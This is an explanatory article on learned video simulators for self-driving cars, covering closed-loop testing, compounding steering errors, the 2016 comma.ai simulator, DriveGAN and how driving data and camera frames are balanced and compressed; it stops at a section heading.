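# Learned video simulators for self-driving cars: predicting future road frames from driver actions

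## What a learned driving simulator does and why one is needed

A learned driving simulator, or driving world model, is a neural network trained on recordings of real driving. It takes the most recent camera frames and the driver's next speed and steering angle, and generates the frame the camera would record next. Developers of self-driving cars use such simulators to train and test driving software when doing so on a real road would be slow or dangerous.

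A learned driving simulator is needed because a recording contains only one course of events. A data-collection car, called the ego vehicle, stores its camera video together with its speed, steering and position in a log. The software that will eventually drive the car is the driving policy. It takes in camera frames and outputs an action: the speed and steering angle for the next step, or something equivalent such as the curvature of the path. Suppose the human driver in a log kept to the middle of the lane, but the policy, given the same frame, steers slightly left. The next frame in the log still shows the road from the middle of the lane, even if the policy's action would have moved the camera ten centimetres to the left.

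Researchers still often test policies on logged drives. In this open-loop test, a program compares each of the policy's choices with the human's, but those choices do not affect what the policy receives next. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the method as low-cost and reproducible, but notes that it cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or recovery from a mistake. In a closed-loop test, every action moves the ego vehicle, and the next frame shows the view from its new position.

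Moving the ego vehicle while everything else follows the log solves only part of the problem. The test suite *DriveE2E* (2025), for example, gives the policy newly generated camera views while the other cars retrace their recorded paths. If the policy brakes where the human did not, the car behind does not react and drives into it. *AETHER* (2026), which presents a simulator with reactive traffic, found that log replay systematically attributes collisions to the driving software when the software did not cause them. According to *MixSim* (2023), the self-driving industry largely relied on non-reactive replay at the time.

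### The task as a function

Santana and Hotz (2016), in *Learning a Driving Simulator*, a paper from the driver-assistance company comma.ai, wrote the task down in a form that still fits:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*X*ₜ, *S*ₜ, *A*ₜ)

Here *X*ₜ stands for the last *n* camera frames up to step *t*, *S*ₜ for the ego vehicle's speeds at those frames and *A*ₜ for its steering angles. The output *x*ₜ₊₁ is the next frame. Each frame is 80 by 160 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so *F* has to predict 38,400 numbers.

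Unlike ordinary video prediction, a learned driving simulator takes speed and steering as inputs, which also makes its predictions harder to check. The log contains the next frame only for the action the driver took. The next frame for any other action is a counterfactual, meaning what the camera would have seen had the driver acted differently, and there is no recording to compare it with. The network has to infer it from other drives in which someone did steer that way.

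The function also leaves out some uncertainty, since a car ahead may or may not brake in the next second. *Video Generation Models as World Models* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the task as *P*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), the probability of each next state *s* given the present state and the action *a*. A simulator of this type draws one possible future from that distribution, so two runs from the same starting point can differ.

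### One turn of the closed loop

The policy receives the current frame and outputs an action, such as a speed of 20 metres per second and a slight left turn. A vehicle model, a small set of equations for how a car responds to its controls, computes the ego vehicle's position and heading a twentieth of a second later. The simulator generates the frame that the camera would record from there, and the policy receives that frame to begin the next step. A rollout is a run of many such steps, in which the simulator takes its own earlier frames as input. Its horizon is the number of seconds it covers before it ends or stops being usable.

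Closed-loop testing is older than learned simulators. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained a network at the chip company NVIDIA to steer from a single front camera, and tested it on recorded video. After each steering command, their program computed the car's new position, then shifted and rotated the next recorded frame to match. It treated everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away, which distorted cars, poles and buildings. Once the virtual car was more than a metre from the lane centre, the program counted an intervention and put it back on course, so the simulation only covered a corridor two metres wide.

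Current systems have no such corridor, but they tend to generate several frames at a time. The single-camera version of *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) generates eight, about a quarter of a second of driving at 30 frames per second, and the car's path for that interval must be fixed in advance. Errors can also spread once the car leaves the recorded drive. *HelloWorld* (2026) couples a learned simulator to a separate driving policy. The policy acts on generated frames, while the simulator builds on its own earlier output and the policy's latest path. Both move steadily further from anything in the recording, and an error in either one becomes an input to the other.

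### How a small steering error grows

Take a straight road, a speed of 20 metres per second and a policy that always steers very slightly left, along a circle with a radius of 2,000 metres. At the front wheels of an ordinary car that is an error of less than a tenth of a degree. Over one frame, at 20 frames per second, the car travels one metre and moves a quarter of a millimetre sideways. In a frame-by-frame open-loop test that quarter of a millimetre is the whole error, because the next frame comes from the log and the car is back in the middle of the lane. In closed loop nothing puts it back:

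| Time | Frames | Heading error | Distance from lane centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 20 | 0.6° | 0.10 m |
| 2 s | 40 | 1.1° | 0.40 m |
| 3 s | 60 | 1.7° | 0.90 m |
| 5 s | 100 | 2.9° | 2.50 m |

Small errors in a car's path grow quickly because each one also turns the car, and the turn carries over into every later frame. Sixty separate errors of a quarter of a millimetre would add up to 15 millimetres, but with the turning, the car drifts 90 centimetres in three seconds. If the car is 1.8 metres wide and started in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, this drift puts a wheel over the line.

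The example assumes that the policy never corrects itself. A good policy would steer back when the lane markings slid to one side, but only if its training had included such frames, and human drivers rarely produce them. Bojarski and colleagues wrote that data from human driving alone is "not sufficient" and that without training in recovery the car slowly drifts off the road. They added artificially shifted and rotated images, each labelled with the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds. An example pictured in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) shows the same weakness in a recent system. Two versions of one policy network start near the edge of the road. The one trained to imitate recorded expert drives steers too little and leaves the road, while the one trained by driving in simulation slows down and returns to its lane.

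*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the general argument. Suppose a policy that imitates an expert makes a mistake with probability ε in situations like those in the expert's recordings. If it only met such situations, it would make about *T*ε mistakes over *T* steps. But the first mistake can lead to a situation the expert never met, where the policy may get every later step wrong, so the expected number of mistakes can reach *T*²ε. With ε at 0.001 and *T* at 100, the expected number rises from 0.1 to as many as 10.

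This worst case does occur in some problems, but the same paper gives two conditions that together rule it out. The error rate ε must hold in the situations that the policy's own driving brings about, and an expert taking over after any single error must incur an extra cost of at most *u*. The bound then falls to *uT*ε, which grows only in proportion to the length of the drive. The first condition is the main reason to train in a simulator as well as test in one. A policy has to practise on the consequences of its own errors, and on a public road that would mean letting a half-trained policy drive. For this reason, *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) trains comma.ai's policy on its own simulated drives.

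The theoretical results are worse for continuous actions such as steering angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some control problems, even with smooth dynamics and a stable expert, the error of simple imitating policies grows exponentially with the length of the run. For example, a deviation that grew by five per cent per step would be about 19 times as large after 60 steps and about 130 times as large after 100. The theorem concerns a family of constructed problems, which may not include lane keeping.

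A policy can get a good open-loop score and still drive badly. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) found in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* that two policies with identical prediction error can differ dramatically in how they drive. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) used longer and harder routes in CARLA, a simulator with hand-written graphics and traffic rules, and found an even weaker correlation between offline scores and driving performance than earlier work had reported. Part of the reason is that driving logs are almost entirely uneventful, so an average over them mostly reflects easy driving.

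*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for seven policies. UniAD, whose planned paths were closest to the recorded ones, came second to last when it had to drive in CARLA, with a driving score of 38. The best driver, Hydra-NeXt, scored 66 although its paths matched the recordings less well. Newer open-loop scores check whether a planned path would hit something, leave the road or make too little progress. They predict closed-loop driving much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight policies, though the sample is small and the closed-loop driving was itself simulated. Some rankings also reversed. SafeDrive, a very cautious policy, ranked third in open loop but fifth in closed loop, where driving too slowly loses points.

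### Where the next frame comes from

A closed loop needs a way to produce views that nobody recorded. In a hand-coded simulator such as CARLA, people have written the physics, traffic rules and 3D graphics, and the program draws the scene from the ego vehicle's new position. Somebody has to model everything that appears in the scene, including how a cyclist wobbles.

A reconstruction-based simulator builds a 3D model from one recorded drive and renders it from new camera positions. *UniSim* (2023) does this with separate models for the background and for moving road users. The images look real near the recorded path but get worse as the camera moves away from it.

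A learned simulator generates each frame with a neural network that has learned how traffic looks and moves from many hours of video. It can show streets and events that were never recorded in a driving log, but it can also depict them inaccurately.

A neural network is essentially a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Large models have billions of weights. To set them, a training program gives the network some frames and actions from a driving log, and the network predicts the next frame. The program then computes the training loss, which measures how far the prediction is from the frame the camera recorded, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this for very many examples. Nobody has to label the data by hand, because the log already contains the next frame.

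Full camera frames are awkward to predict because, at 704 by 1,280 pixels, each holds 2.7 million numbers, most of them nearly the same as their neighbours. Most systems therefore use one network to compress each frame into a latent, a much shorter list of numbers that a second network can decode into a picture, and predict latents instead of full frames. To get from one frame to a long drive, the simulator appends each prediction to its input and predicts again. This is called autoregressive generation. Errors can compound in the simulator as they do in the policy, because a slightly blurred lane marking in one predicted frame becomes part of the input for the next.

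In 2016 Santana and Hotz's comma.ai network produced highway frames of 80 by 160 pixels. In 2026 *NVIDIA OmniDreams* generates 720p video from a single camera's viewpoint, with 70 times as many pixels per frame, and runs faster than real time at 68 frames per second on one graphics processor. Rollouts have also become longer, reaching 30 seconds in *ZYT-World* (2026) and 45 seconds with seven cameras in *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), which also feeds generated video to the carmaker's own driving software in closed loop. The comma.ai project has reached its users' cars, and the company's release notes for *openpilot 0.11* describe its driving model as the first robotics agent trained entirely in a learned simulation.

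## A complete small example: the comma.ai simulator of 2016

In the summer of 2016, Eder Santana, an intern at comma.ai, and George Hotz, the company's founder, built a learned simulator from two small models. An autoencoder compresses each camera frame into a latent of 2,048 numbers. A transition network predicts the next frame's latent from the current frame's latent and the car's speed and steering angle. Santana and Hotz trained the two models separately so they could debug each on its own. comma.ai's 2025 simulator, by Goff and colleagues, also pairs a compressor with a dynamics model, both built from newer parts.

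A network trained to predict pixels directly can reach a low error by more or less copying its input, because consecutive frames of a road video are so similar. Santana had seen this known problem in earlier work. The authors also wanted a short description of each frame because probabilities, and therefore control methods, are hard to define over tens of thousands of pixel values.

### The recordings

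comma.ai mounted a camera behind the windshield of an Acura ILX and recorded 20 frames per second. It released 7.25 hours of this driving, about 522,000 frames, which was only part of what Santana and Hotz used. The project's own description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *commaai/research*, calls it "largely highway driving" and lists 11 recordings made between January and June 2016. There is some city driving too, by day and by night, according to *End-to-End Deep Learning for Steering Autonomous Vehicles Considering Temporal Dependencies* (2017).

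The logs also include the car's rotation, which the simulator did not use, and time stamps that link each frame to the sensor readings from that moment. Santana and Hotz cropped each frame to its central 160 by 320 pixels, halved its height and width, and rescaled the colour values to between −1 and 1.

### Compressing a frame to 2,048 numbers

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which produces the latent, and a decoder, which restores the picture from it. The simplest way to train the pair is to minimise the squared difference between each pixel of the original and decoded pictures. Santana and Hotz tried this and got blurred roads. The dashes between lanes merged into one long line, and the edges of the car ahead disappeared. A driving program needs the separate dashes because their movement shows the car's own speed, and it needs the edges because they help to show how far away the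 car ahead is.

The dashes merge because drawing grey reduces the decoder's average squared error. Suppose the latent does not record exactly where the dashes lie, so a given pixel on the line is equally likely to be white paint (1) or dark asphalt (0). If the decoder always draws white, its squared error is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, for an average of 0.5. If it draws a grey of 0.5, the error is always 0.25. Grey is the best choice for every pixel along the line, so the dashes become a continuous grey stripe.

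Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015), in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, had worked on the same problem with pictures of faces. A picture shifted slightly to one side can have a large pixel error although a person would barely notice the shift. Their remedy was to add a third network, the discriminator, which receives a picture and outputs the probability that it is real. The comma.ai autoencoder used their method, whose loss has three terms:

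*L* = *L*_prior + *L*_feature + *L*_GAN

**The prior term** keeps the latents close together. For each of the 2,048 positions, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and during training the program draws the latent at random from the normal distribution they define. *L*_prior measures how far this distribution is from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. For one position it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is 0 when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and 2 when μ = 2 and σ = 1. The term is meant to leave no gaps between the latents of different frames, so that a slightly wrong prediction still decodes into a road. In 2,048 dimensions, nearly all draws from the standard normal distribution lie about 45 units from the origin. The authors expected realistic pictures as long as predicted latents stayed in that region.

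**The feature term** replaces the pixel-by-pixel comparison. The program passes the original and the decoded picture through the discriminator and takes the mean squared difference between their values at its third layer. These values describe local patterns such as edges, so a missing dash should increase this term more than a slightly displaced one.

**The adversarial term**, *L*_GAN, sets the decoder and the discriminator against each other. Write *E* for the encoder, *G* for the decoder, *D* for the discriminator, *x* for a real frame and *u* for a random latent. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise

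log *D*(*x*) + log(1 − *D*(*G*(*u*))) + log(1 − *D*(*G*(*E*(*x*))))

This sum is high when the discriminator gives real frames a probability near 1 and decoded pictures a probability near 0. Training pushes the decoder the other way, towards pictures the discriminator rates as real. The discriminator could easily detect a solid stripe where real roads have dashes, so the decoder has to draw dashes.

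The prior and feature terms train the encoder, the feature and adversarial terms train the decoder, and only the adversarial term trains the discriminator. If the feature term also trained the discriminator, the discriminator could reduce the feature error to zero by giving the same output for every picture.

Training took two million updates of 64 frames each. The sharp and blurred autoencoders ended with similar pixel errors, so no one could have told from that score which one preserved the lane marks. The squared-error version's one advantage was that it learned to draw curved lane marks sooner.

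### Following one prediction through the equations

With the autoencoder finished, Santana and Hotz froze its weights, encoded the video at 5 frames per second and trained the transition network on the latents. It is a recurrent network, meaning that it carries a list of numbers *h* from step to step as a memory:

*h*ₜ₊₁ = tanh(*Wh*ₜ + *Vz*ₜ + *Uc*ₜ)

*z̃*ₜ₊₁ = *Ah*ₜ₊₁

*z*ₜ is the current latent, *c*ₜ holds speed and steering angle, and *z̃*ₜ₊₁ is the predicted next latent. *W*, *V*, *U* and *A* are tables of weights, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

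For a toy version, let the latent have just two numbers. One gives how far right of centre the lane appears in the picture, and the other how large the car ahead appears. (The real 2,048 numbers have no such assigned meanings.) Let the memory also have two numbers, let positive steering mean left, and choose weights that give

*h*₁ → tanh(0.5*h*₁ + 0.5*z*₁ + 0.4 × steering)

*h*₂ → tanh(0.5*h*₂ + 0.5*z*₂ + 0.2 × speed)

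with *A* passing both results on unchanged. The car starts in the middle of its lane behind another car, so *h* and *z* are both (0, 0.5). Speed and steering, in scaled units, are both 0.5.

| | Lane position | Size of car ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.5 |
| After one step | tanh(0.2) = 0.197 | tanh(0.6) = 0.537 |
| After two steps | tanh(0.397) = 0.378 | tanh(0.637) = 0.563 |

The camera has turned left, so the lane moves to the right in the picture. The car ahead also looks slightly larger. With steering at 0, the lane position would have stayed at 0. For the second step, the network uses its own first prediction as input. The decoder can turn either latent into a frame.

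During training, the encoder turns the recorded next frame into the two numbers that the model should have predicted. If these are (0.25, 0.52), the mean squared error of the first prediction is about 0.0015, and the training program adjusts the four weight tables to reduce it. The program never compares a predicted picture with a camera frame.

Each training sequence had 15 frames, or three seconds of driving. The network received real latents for the first five frames and its own outputs for the other ten, as it would in a rollout. The program treated those outputs as fixed inputs and did not backpropagate later errors through them.

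### Twenty seconds of road, without curves

In rollouts, the decoded pictures still showed a road with lanes after 100 frames, or 20 seconds at 5 frames per second. That is ten times as long as the stretches in training when the model was fed its own predictions. From different starting frames, the simulator produced common highway events, including passing, closing in on a car and falling behind a car ahead. But it could not simulate curves. When Santana and Hotz started it with frames from a bend, it quickly straightened the lanes and continued ahead.

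The evidence for all this is sample pictures and the paper's description of them. The paper gives no error score for the predicted frames, no comparison with a trivial method such as repeating the last frame, and no description of a test on recordings kept out of training. Testing on separate recordings matters for these data because *End-to-End Deep Learning for Steering* found that mixing frames from the same recordings into the training and test sets makes steering prediction much easier.

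The paper also does not compare two rollouts from the same frame with different steering, the test that would distinguish a simulator from an ordinary video predictor. It does not state which speeds and steering angles the network received during its rollouts. The authors left control for later work and did not run a driving policy in the simulator.

They did not investigate why the curves failed either. One of several plausible causes is a shortage of curves in the data. *End to End Vehicle Lateral Control Using a Single Fisheye Camera* (2018) found that more than 90 per cent of the steering-wheel angles in another driving dataset were within ten degrees of straight ahead, and that a steering network trained on the whole dataset was biased towards going straight. *Driving into the Future* (2023), which presents a much later learned simulator, attributes weak performance on rare combinations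 of speed and steering to the same imbalance. The paper sorts its clips into a grid by speed and steering angle and draws 36 from each cell.

The squared error on latents may have made the imbalance worse. If nine similar moments in the data lead to a straight road and one leads to a bend, the single prediction with the lowest expected error lies nine tenths of the way from the bend to the straight road. A rollout repeats this averaging at every step. *Learning Dynamics Model in Reinforcement Learning by Incorporating the Long Term Future* (2019) reports a similar result in a car-racing game, where a plain recurrent network often generated straight roads with pieces missing, while a network trained to take the longer future into account generated curves. The game's tracks are closed circuits full of bends, so a lack of curves in the data cannot fully explain the straight roads.

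The steering input may be another cause. At the same wheel angle, a car at 30 metres per second changes direction about three times as fast as one at 10, so the effect of steering depends on speed multiplied by angle. The transition equation only adds the two, so any interaction between them has to come from tanh. The steering data were also unreliable at low speeds, where the sharpest bends occur. *Learning to Steer by Mimicking Features from Heterogeneous Auxiliary Networks* (2018) discarded all frames from this dataset below 15 metres per second because of erroneous readings. If the rollouts happened to use a steering angle of zero, the network would have learned to associate that angle with a straight road.

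Santana and Hotz noted that the autoencoder was slow to learn curved lane marks, and suggested encoding the steering angle along with the pixels. They expected stronger recurrent networks to give better results, and left multiplying the action with the latent for future work.

### Atari games and PredNet

Networks that predicted video game frames already multiplied image features by action features, so that each action could transform the picture in its own way. In *Action-Conditional Video Prediction using Deep Networks in Atari Games*, Oh and colleagues (2015) trained such networks on about 500,000 frames per game to predict the next frame from earlier frames and the player's action. They trained first on predictions one step ahead, then three, then five, and got realistic frames over about 100 steps in some games.

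Oh and colleagues also tested whether the predictions were useful for control, which the comma.ai paper did not. They gave a game-playing program predicted frames in place of real ones. In three of five games, it scored much better than random play when 100 steps passed between corrections. For comparison, they trained a network that received no actions. Its pixel error was only slightly higher in most games, because the object the player controls fills a small part of the screen, but the program played much worse with its frames. Small objects such as bullets, which are as small on screen as a distant pedestrian in a driving video, often vanished from the predictions because they contribute little to the squared error.

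*Deep Predictive Coding Networks for Video Prediction and Unsupervised Learning* (2016) describes PredNet, a network that predicted real road video but took no action as input. PredNet was trained on about 41,000 frames from a car in Germany and tested on video from Los Angeles, where its squared error was 0.0031, compared with 0.0080 for copying the last frame. In a version trained on comma.ai's recordings, a linear formula fitted to the network's internal values with only 1,000 labelled examples accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in steering angle. Next-frame prediction can therefore teach a network a good deal about how the car is turning, even on mostly highway video, which makes it less likely that the 2016 simulator failed on curves simply because the recordings contained too little information about them.

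### From 2017 to DriveGAN

*Recurrent Environment Simulators* (2017) applied the approach to a 3D car-racing game, again multiplying actions with the network's memory. The model predicted 100 or 200 steps with recorded actions, and a person could also play inside it. Because a person makes choices that are not in the recording, this was an early check on how well a learned simulator works with unfamiliar driving.

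In *Practical Issues of Action-conditioned Next Image Prediction*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues at Huawei (2018) trained several networks on comma.ai's recordings of drives from January to May 2016 and tested them on drives from June. The recurrent Atari design had a squared error of 0.0073, only slightly better than the 0.0079 for repeating the last frame. The Atari design without recurrence reached 0.0024. A variant that copied the action's values to every position in the grid of image features reached 0.0007, with fewer than one million weights instead of 37 million. With 16 past frames instead of four, its error fell to 0.00036.

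Zhu and colleagues concluded that how the action enters the network matters most. Their comparison does not quite isolate this factor, because the old design also passed the picture through layers that discard its spatial layout, which they name as a further cause of blur. Their scores also cover only the next frame predicted from real ones. At 20 frames per second, that is a twentieth of a second ahead, too short a time for steering to change the view much.

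*DriveGAN* (Kim, Philion and colleagues, 2021) used far more data, 160 hours of highway and city driving at 256 by 256 pixels and 8 frames per second. Like the comma.ai system, it combines a variational and adversarial autoencoder with a recurrent network for the transitions, but it divides the latent into two parts. The "content" is a grid of numbers that describes what is where in the picture. The "theme" is a single list of numbers for properties of the whole scene, such as weather and background colour.

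The decoder enforces this division by using the theme only to rescale and shift its internal image features, by the same amounts at every position. Changing the theme can therefore turn a clear day into a rainy one, but it cannot put a tree by the roadside. A user can add or remove a tree or a building by clicking on a cell of the content grid and replacing its numbers.

The transition network also has two branches. One receives the action, given as speed and rate of turning, and predicts the features that depend on it, such as the layout of the road. The other predicts features such as the types of objects without receiving the action. During training, a discriminator also received latent sequences paired with the wrong actions and learned to reject them. This penalised the simulator for ignoring the actions, which no part of the 2016 loss had done directly.

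Kim and colleagues measured separately how realistic the generated video was and how closely it followed the actions. For realism they used the Fréchet video distance (FVD), which compares the statistics of generated and real clips. For the actions, they trained a network to estimate the action from two consecutive real frames, applied it to generated frames and measured how far its estimates were from the actions the simulator had received. Lower is better on both measures. One competing model, World Model, pairs a variational autoencoder with a recurrent network, much as comma.ai did. Another, GameGAN, was designed to imitate video games.

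| System, on real driving | FVD | Action error |
|---|---|---|
| World Model | 2,796 | 0.72 |
| World Model with DriveGAN's autoencoder | 592 | 0.89 |
| GameGAN | 801 | 0.64 |
| DriveGAN | 518 | 0.41 |
| Real video | – | 0.16 |

Most of DriveGAN's advantage in realism over World Model came from its autoencoder, since World Model's video was almost as realistic when it used the same one. But World Model's action error rose with this change and was the highest of the six systems compared. A simulator can generate convincing road video while following the driver's inputs poorly. DriveGAN followed them best, but its action error was still two and a half times that of real video, and the test sequences lasted only 4.5 seconds.

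DriveGAN could also replay a recorded drive with changes. An optimisation program searched for the actions and random numbers that would make the simulator reproduce the recording, and a user could then substitute other actions. In one example, Kim and colleagues took the actions from a video in which the car moved slightly left and applied them to a different scene. The other vehicle appeared in the same place, and the ego vehicle changed lanes and slid towards it.

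## Driving recordings and the compression of camera frames

DriveGAN was trained on 160 hours of driving. comma.ai's 2025 simulator, by Goff and colleagues, used up to 400,000 one-minute segments (about 6,700 hours), and the one in *openpilot 0.11* used 2.5 million minutes (about 41,700 hours). comma.ai found that generated images improved with more data and more weights.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* uses two sets of driving recordings from 15 countries. The first, of 16,600 hours, teaches the model what road video looks like. The second, of 4,944 hours, has precise annotations of lanes and road users, which the model needs in order to follow instructions. Two older projects had less video. In *GAIA-1*, Hu, Russell and colleagues (2023) trained a simulator for the self-driving company Wayve on 4,700 hours from London. In *Generalized Predictive Model for Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Gao and colleagues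 gathered 2,059 hours, including 1,747 from YouTube, for a model called GenAD. Totals in hours are not directly comparable across projects, since NVIDIA's cars carry seven cameras and comma.ai trains on two views at five frames per second.

### What one training example contains

A training example is a short clip with a description of the car's motion at every frame. In *GAIA-1*, an example has 26 frames covering about four seconds, each with the car's speed and the curvature of its path, and sometimes a line of text about the scene. Examples from comma.ai contain two seconds of past frames, up to seven seconds for the model to generate, and one second of frames that come after those. Six numbers describe the motion between frames, three for the change in position and three for rotation.

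The camera and the car's other sensors take readings at different moments, so a program has to align them by their time stamps. Suppose the camera records a frame at 10.02 seconds, and the speed sensor gave 19.8 metres per second at 10.00 seconds and 20.2 at 10.05. The frame is two fifths of the way from the first reading to the second, so the car's interpolated speed is 19.96 metres per second. NVIDIA also interpolates the positions of other road users, which a detection program locates ten times per second, to match video at 30 frames per second.

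If the steering readings arrive late, the picture starts to turn before the recorded steering changes, and the model learns a false connection between the two. In *Action Forcing*, Sundar, Hou and colleagues (2026) had this problem with video from small remote-controlled rovers on city pavements. Network delay had made the recorded commands so unreliable that they destabilised training, so the team discarded the commands.

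Cameras with different frame rates cause a similar difficulty. *GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues), Wayve's successor to *GAIA-1*, combines video from cameras running at 20, 25 and 30 frames per second. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels 1 metre between frames at 20 frames per second, but only 67 centimetres at 30. The model therefore receives each frame's timestamp as an input.

### Reducing the share of straight driving

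In the driving logs used for *X-World* (2026), a multi-camera simulator, the car drives normally 74.8 per cent of the time and stands still 21.0 per cent. All other kinds of speeding up or slowing down make up the remaining 4.2 per cent.

Hu and colleagues corrected the imbalance by discarding common clips at random. If a category makes up a share *p* of the recordings, its clips get a sampling weight proportional to 1/*p*^α. The exponent α sets the strength of the correction. With 90 straight clips and 10 turns, the formula gives:

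| α | Straight clips kept | Turns kept | Share of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 10 | 25% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 50% |

Full balance would throw away 80 of the 100 clips. Hu and colleagues chose 0.5 as a compromise. They balanced the compressor's data by place and weather, which determine what a street looks like, and added speed and steering for the frame predictor. Russell and colleagues stress that they balance combinations of features, since a set with enough snow and enough sharp turns may still have hardly any sharp turns in snow. They also keep a minimum time between clips so that the same few seconds do not enter the set repeatedly.

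Repeating clips of rare actions can make a small dataset more balanced without discarding any clips. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes a simulator trained on about 15,600 clips, in which each turn appears five times. The published figures imply that this raised the share of turns from about 13 to 42 per cent and cut straight driving from 55 to 37 per cent. The copies don't show the model any new junctions, but repetition can be enough to teach a rare action. Sundar and colleagues found only about 55 minutes of sustained reversing in 2,000 hours of rover video, and their model learned to reverse after they repeated that footage six times.

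Other filters remove faulty or repetitive recordings. NVIDIA discards clips in which the car's recorded position jumps, uses a vision-language model to find camera faults, and thins out clips that resemble each other in both path and appearance, such as straight highway driving. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* keeps only clips with a motion score between 2 and 14, which removes near-static and unstable footage. The upper limit could also remove real emergency manoeuvres.

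Wayve sets aside whole areas of the map for testing, to check whether a simulator can generate streets that were not in its training data. Randomly selected clips from familiar roads would not test this.

### Estimating actions for web video

Driving videos on YouTube offer variety, but they have no record of speed or steering, and the camera's focal length and position are usually unknown. Yang and colleagues estimate that their collection covers at least 244 cities in 40 countries. They chose 2,139 videos from 43 uploaders, cut off the introductions and endings, and used automatic captions to help remove black, blurred or watermarked frames.

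To supply the missing actions, Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on a labelled dataset with 14 types of manoeuvre and applied it to four-second stretches of the web video. The resulting labels are commands such as "turn left", which let a user ask for a turn but are far too coarse to simulate a steering error of a tenth of a degree. For finer control, they had to train the model further with the car's future path as an input.

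Researchers can also estimate the car's path from the video itself. *GEM* (Hassan, Stapf and colleagues, 2024) first estimated the camera's optical properties and the distance of each point in the scene, then worked out the camera's movement from how fixed points shift between frames. The main difficulty is scale, because a single camera would record the same video if every distance in the street doubled and the car drove twice as fast. On nuScenes, a dataset with recorded positions, the estimated paths were off by 1.68 metres, or 0.48 metres after a correction for overall scale.

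Sundar and colleagues avoided camera calibration. Their program follows a grid of 100 points for half a second and records how far each one moves across and down, which gives 200 numbers. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the patterns that account for most of the variation in a dataset, then reduces these to a few. The first pattern corresponded to forward and backward motion and explained about 60 per cent of the variation, while the second corresponded to turning and explained about 20 per cent. Neither is in metres per second, because the same speed moves nearby points further across the picture than distant ones. The method may also be harder to apply to cars than to rovers, since other traffic moves fast and can fill much of the view.

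A network can also learn the whole task of inferring driver actions from video, as did the one that measured DriveGAN's action error. Developers train such a network, called an inverse dynamics model, on a small labelled set and then use it to label a large unlabelled one. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, warns that errors in these labels are concentrated in rare situations, where the simulator most needs reliable labels. This weakens the case for web video, because rare situations are a large part of its appeal.

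*Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) examines models that need no action labels. One network compresses the difference between two frames into a short code, and another predicts the second frame from the first frame and the code. The code can represent anything that changed between the frames, and different people, cars and robots film the videos, so simulating a driver's actions still requires finding out which code corresponds to steering left.

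### From pixels to latents

The comma.ai autoencoder of 2016 turned the 38,400 numbers in a frame into a flat list of 2,048. A common later design preserves the layout of the picture. The autoencoder in *GEM* divides height and width by eight and stores four numbers, called channels, at each position of the smaller grid. A frame of 128 by 256 pixels in three colours has 98,304 numbers. Its latent is a grid of 16 by 32 positions with four channels, also 2,048 numbers in total, so four numbers replace the 192 colour values of each 8-by-8 block.

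comma.ai's current compressor is more generous. It encodes a narrow and a wide view of that size together, with 32 channels per position, and so shrinks the data only twelvefold. During training, a program hides random patches of the input, and the compressor has to restore the full picture. The purpose is to produce latents that are easy to predict as well as easy to decode. comma.ai tested this by training a small image generator on the latents of several compressors, and rated the masked version 2.7 times better than its baseline.

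**A discrete tokenizer** replaces each piece of an image with an entry from a fixed list. In *GAIA-1*, the encoder converts each 16-by-16-pixel block into a set of numbers, finds the most similar of 8,192 learned entries and stores only its index, called a token. A frame of 288 by 512 pixels becomes 576 tokens of 13 bits each, about 470 times fewer bits than the original. Predicting the next frame then works like predicting the next word in a language model. Hu and colleagues also trained the tokens to match the features of DINO, an image-recognition network, so that patches showing the same kind of thing, such as road or vehicles, get similar entries.

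Rounding to the nearest entry loses detail. The image decoder also treated each frame separately, so the video was inconsistent from frame to frame. Wayve had to train a second decoder, with 2.6 billion weights, to steady it. In *GAIA-2* the company went back to continuous numbers and reported smoother motion and more faithful pictures.

**A video autoencoder** also compresses time. The encoder in *GAIA-2* turns eight consecutive frames into one latent and divides height and width by 32, but keeps 64 channels. The decoder processes three latents together to restore 24 frames, so that objects move consistently across the boundaries. The training loss still resembles the one from 2016. It combines pixel errors, differences in image features and, for the decoder at the end of training, an adversarial term. The prior term, which keeps the latents close together, has a weight of one millionth.

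| Compressor | Input | Latent | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| comma.ai, 2016 | 80 × 160 × 3 | 2,048 | 19 times |
| Image autoencoder, as in the example | 128 × 256 × 3 | 16 × 32 × 4 | 48 times |
| *openpilot 0.11* | 2 views of 128 × 256 × 3 | 16 × 32 × 32 | 12 times |
| Hu and colleagues | 288 × 512 × 3 | 576 tokens | 470 times, in bits |
| Russell and colleagues | 24 frames of 448 × 960 × 3 | 3 × 14 × 30 × 64 | 384 times |

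Compressing time also makes the simulator less responsive. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* packs four frames into each latent and generates two latents at a time, so the car's path must be fixed eight frames in advance.

### What compression loses

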